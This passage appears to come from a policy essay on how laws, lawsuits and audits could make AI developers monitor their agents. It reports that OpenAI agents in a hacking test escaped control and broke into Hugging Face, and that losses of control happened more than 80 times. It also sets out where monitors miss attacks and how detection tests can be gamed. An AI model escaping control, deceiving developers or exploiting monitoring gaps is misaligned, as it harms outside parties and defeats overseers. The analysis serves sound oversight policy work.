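Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would have to qualify some other way. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke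 it. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, though not one designed to see whether they would deceive the company, so lawyers could argue either way. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on large developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

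The EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act set training compute thresholds that determine which models or companies they cover. None of them specifies how much inference compute a company must use for monitoring or what share of harmful cases its monitors must catch. A company whose monitor catches only 20% of harmful cases could still comply fully with the reporting rules, because it can report only what it finds.

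### The White House accord

The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight.

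The accord had no dates until the White House published a schedule, after the companies met the government's AI task force in December. Stan (2026) sets out the schedule in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
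| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These commitments are about process, so a company could meet the December deadlines with a small team, a signed contract and a published plan. The auditors would also start a month before the company had to have minimum standards to audit against, and Stan points out that they have no deadline for finishing. Each company sets its own standards, so one might require a monitor on every agent and another only on its newest model.

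In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms for the companies as press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. But the White House is considering whether to turn the framework into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A comprehensive AI bill is also before Congress.

The outside audits could still matter if the auditors see monitoring data and can publish what they find. A public promise can also have legal consequences without a new law, because a company that breaks it may have misled its customers. California makes this argument as part of its case against OpenAI.

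### The Learned Hand formula

American courts have a well-known test for how much care a person or company owes to others. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, decided in 1947. A barge broke loose in New York harbour during wartime, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner was partly at fault for leaving nobody on board. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of taking a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if:

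B < P × L

Keeping an attendant on board during working hours was cheap, and the harbour was crowded, so the court found the owner partly at fault.

Few precautions eliminate a risk, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. It also matters whether a court considers precautions one at a time or together. In an invented example, a company runs a dangerous test that could do $50 million of harm to outsiders.

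| Added precaution | Added cost | Probability of harm afterwards | Expected harm the step prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | |
| A model reads all transcripts once a day | $100,000 | 6% | $2 million |
| A model reads them in real time | $400,000 | 3% | $1.5 million |
| A person watches every run | $3 million | 2% | $500,000 |

All three precautions together cost $3.5 million and prevent $4 million of harm, so the package passes the test. But the last precaution, the human observers, costs $3 million and prevents only $500,000 of harm. A court that considered each precaution separately would require only the two automated checks. It would be applying the marginal spending rule after the event and counting the harm to outsiders.

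If courts could apply the formula perfectly, a deployer that expected to pay for negligence would choose the right amount of monitoring. In practice, a judge or jury estimates the probability of the accident after it has happened, when it is easy to think that it was always likely. A plaintiff also has to name a specific precaution that the company should have taken, so a claim that it should have run its existing monitor on a particular test is much stronger than a claim that it should have spent more on monitoring.

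### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control only days later, when Hugging Face told it, and Bonta cites this as evidence of alarming gaps in its monitoring.

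The case covers more than one incident. OpenAI told Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also argues that other businesses and the public shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is a legal version of the argument about harm to outsiders.

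OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, also quotes him as saying the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

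Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the state's public nuisance law. The suit doesn't claim negligence, so the Hand formula won't decide it directly. The court may still reason similarly, because California courts weigh the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the conduct when deciding whether a nuisance is unreasonable.

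The formula also shows which facts matter. Suppose the hacking test used $1 million of compute, an invented figure. At the roughly 20% overhead that OpenAI later reported, monitoring would have cost $200,000. If monitoring would have lowered the chance of a break-in by 10 percentage points, it was worth doing as long as a break-in would cost outsiders more than $2 million. If it would have lowered the chance by only 1 point, the harm would have to exceed $20 million.

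OpenAI's own replay supports the higher figure. In it, the company's newer monitoring system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach, leaving plenty of time to stop the agents. But staff had already let the tests continue despite several earlier warnings, and if they would have treated another alert the same way, another monitor would have prevented little. Those warnings also made a serious incident look more likely, which strengthens the case that OpenAI should have paused the tests, even if pausing would have cost much more than monitoring.

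Pusateri's point about other laboratories would be a weak defence to a negligence claim. Hand dealt with a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper*, decided in 1932. Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radio to receive the weather forecast. Hand held their owner liable even though most tugboats at the time had no such radio, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. Common practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, but OpenAI would have a better defence if it could show that precautions against such incidents would have been too expensive for any laboratory or wouldn't have worked.

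Four nonprofits have also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California competition law, in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They are asking for court orders rather than damages.

The possible penalties in California's suit depend heavily on how the court counts violations. The law allows up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be at most $400,000, less than OpenAI was reportedly spending each day to investigate its agents' unauthorized activity. If the court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, the total could be thousands of times higher. In 2022, a California appeals court counted individual misleading communications and upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its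 pelvic mesh implants.

A court order could cost OpenAI more than the penalties. Bonta wants the court to make the company stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, and a judge could do this by ordering particular safeguards. Such an order would be a process rule for one company, enforceable through fines for contempt.

The claims that OpenAI misled the public don't depend on whether it spent the right amount. A company that promises constant oversight and provides less may be liable even if the lower level was reasonable. This encourages companies to describe their monitoring honestly, but a cautious lawyer may advise them to publish less about it.

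The Hand formula applies more directly in Florida, where the attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harms to ChatGPT users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the claims include negligence and strict liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. The court then doesn't have to work out what monitoring would have cost or achieved. The company does that calculation itself, with far better data than a jury would have. However, strict liability usually requires a defective product or an unusually dangerous activity, and courts have little experience applying either idea to an AI model.

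### Measuring monitoring instead of spending

Disclosure laws could require figures that show whether monitoring works. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines how companies check their internal agents' work after the fact. It finds that Anthropic and OpenAI have published too little for outsiders to judge how well their monitoring systems work overall. Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of those attacks pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. GovAI also doubts that OpenAI's comparison of its monitoring with employees' own reports shows much.

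GovAI asks companies to publish four measures:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of simulated attacks that the system sends to a human reviewer
- the share of those attacks that the reviewer then escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection

It adds that the simulated attacks have to resemble what a real misaligned model might do, because otherwise the results mean little.

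The first three numbers can be multiplied to estimate how much harm the whole system catches. Suppose a company's monitor flags 95% of simulated attacks. Later filters drop a quarter of those, so 71% reach a person, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they see. If the company monitors 80% of its agents' work, and attacks are spread evenly, it catches:

80% × 71% × 90% = 51%

A company that published only its monitor's flag rate would report 95%, although it misses almost half of the attacks.

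Separate figures for each type of deployment would have been useful before the Hugging Face break-in, because a company-wide average could have looked good even though the hacking evaluation was unmonitored.

The four measures don't include a false positive rate, so a company could raise the share of attacks that reach reviewers by sending them more cases of every kind. The third measure gives some protection against this, because tired reviewers will miss more attacks, but only if they can't tell which cases are tests. Publishing the number of cases per reviewer would also help. An average detection time isn't enough either, since the median could be ten minutes even if one attack in ten went unnoticed for a week.

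Publishing detailed coverage figures could help attackers find the most weakly monitored deployments, so a company might give those figures to a regulator or an outside evaluator and publish only a summary. An evaluator with access to the company's systems could also check how the company chose its test attacks, which readers of a published number can't do.

### A required compute share or a required detection rate

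A regulator that wanted to go beyond disclosure could require every deployer to spend, say, 5% of its inference compute on monitoring. It could check compliance from computing records, without estimating the harm or designing a test. The rule would also stop competitors from undercutting one another by dropping their monitors, and a company couldn't satisfy it by tuning its monitor to pass a test.

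Compute is a poor measure of detection. Suppose one deployer uses a model as large as the one it monitors to review a random 5% of sessions. Its overhead, measured in operations, is about 5%, so it complies with the rule, but even with 90% recall it catches only 4.5% of harmful sessions. Suppose another deployer runs a probe on every session and escalates the suspicious ones. It breaks the rule because its overhead is only 1%, even though it catches 80% of harmful sessions.

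A compute requirement would also have removed much of the reason to improve monitors. Anthropic cut the overhead of its weapons classifiers from 23.7% to about 1%, but under a 5% minimum it could have kept only part of that reduction. The requirement would also need to define in detail how overhead is measured, because the same review of a long agent session can add 14% when measured by list prices and about 100% when measured by operations.

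Requiring a minimum detection rate avoids these problems, and testing it takes fairly few attacks. If the regulator wants to be 95% confident that a monitor catches at least 90% of a given kind of attack, it can run 29 independent test attacks and require the monitor to catch them all. With 100 attacks, the monitor would have to catch at least 96. The regulator should also limit false positives, which is easy to check because harmless sessions are plentiful. If a monitor flags none of 6,000 harmless sessions, the regulator can be 95% confident that the monitor's false positive rate is no higher than about 0.05%.

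The hard part is making the attacks realistic. The calculation covers only attacks like those in the test, and a monitor that catches 96 of 100 known jailbreaks may miss a new one. Companies would also train their monitors on any attacks they had seen. The regulator would have to keep the attacks secret, replace them often and pay skilled people to write them.

Requiring a detection rate therefore works better for some harms than for others. Red-teamers have spent thousands of hours attacking weapons classifiers, and experts can judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, so a regulator could build a reasonable test from that experience. Simulated attacks are much less convincing as tests for agents that hide what they are doing, and requiring a high score on them could give false confidence.

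For those agents, it makes more sense to require coverage first. A regulator could require some monitor on every session in which a capable model uses tools, including internal tests, and a response to serious alerts from someone with the authority to stop the work. As with any process rule, companies may do only the minimum. But this rule would have applied to OpenAI's hacking evaluation, whereas a company-wide compute share might have left that evaluation unmonitored. The rule is also simple to enforce, as it was at TD Bank, because a regulator can check whether each session had a monitor.

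Small deployers need different treatment because a good set of secret attacks costs about the same to run against a shop's chatbot as against a product with millions of users, whereas the cost of spending a set share of compute on monitoring shrinks with the size of the business. The regulator could test the supplier's monitor once and let the supplier's customers rely on the result, as long as they leave the monitor on and don't give the model powers that the test didn't cover.

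Regulators could also borrow the European payment rule and reward good results with fewer restrictions. They might allow a deployer whose monitors did well on secret tests to let its agents take larger actions without human approval, just as a payment firm with little fraud can skip authentication on larger purchases. The reward should depend on the test results rather than the number of incidents the deployer reports, because otherwise a company that found 80 losses of control would do worse than one that had never looked for them.
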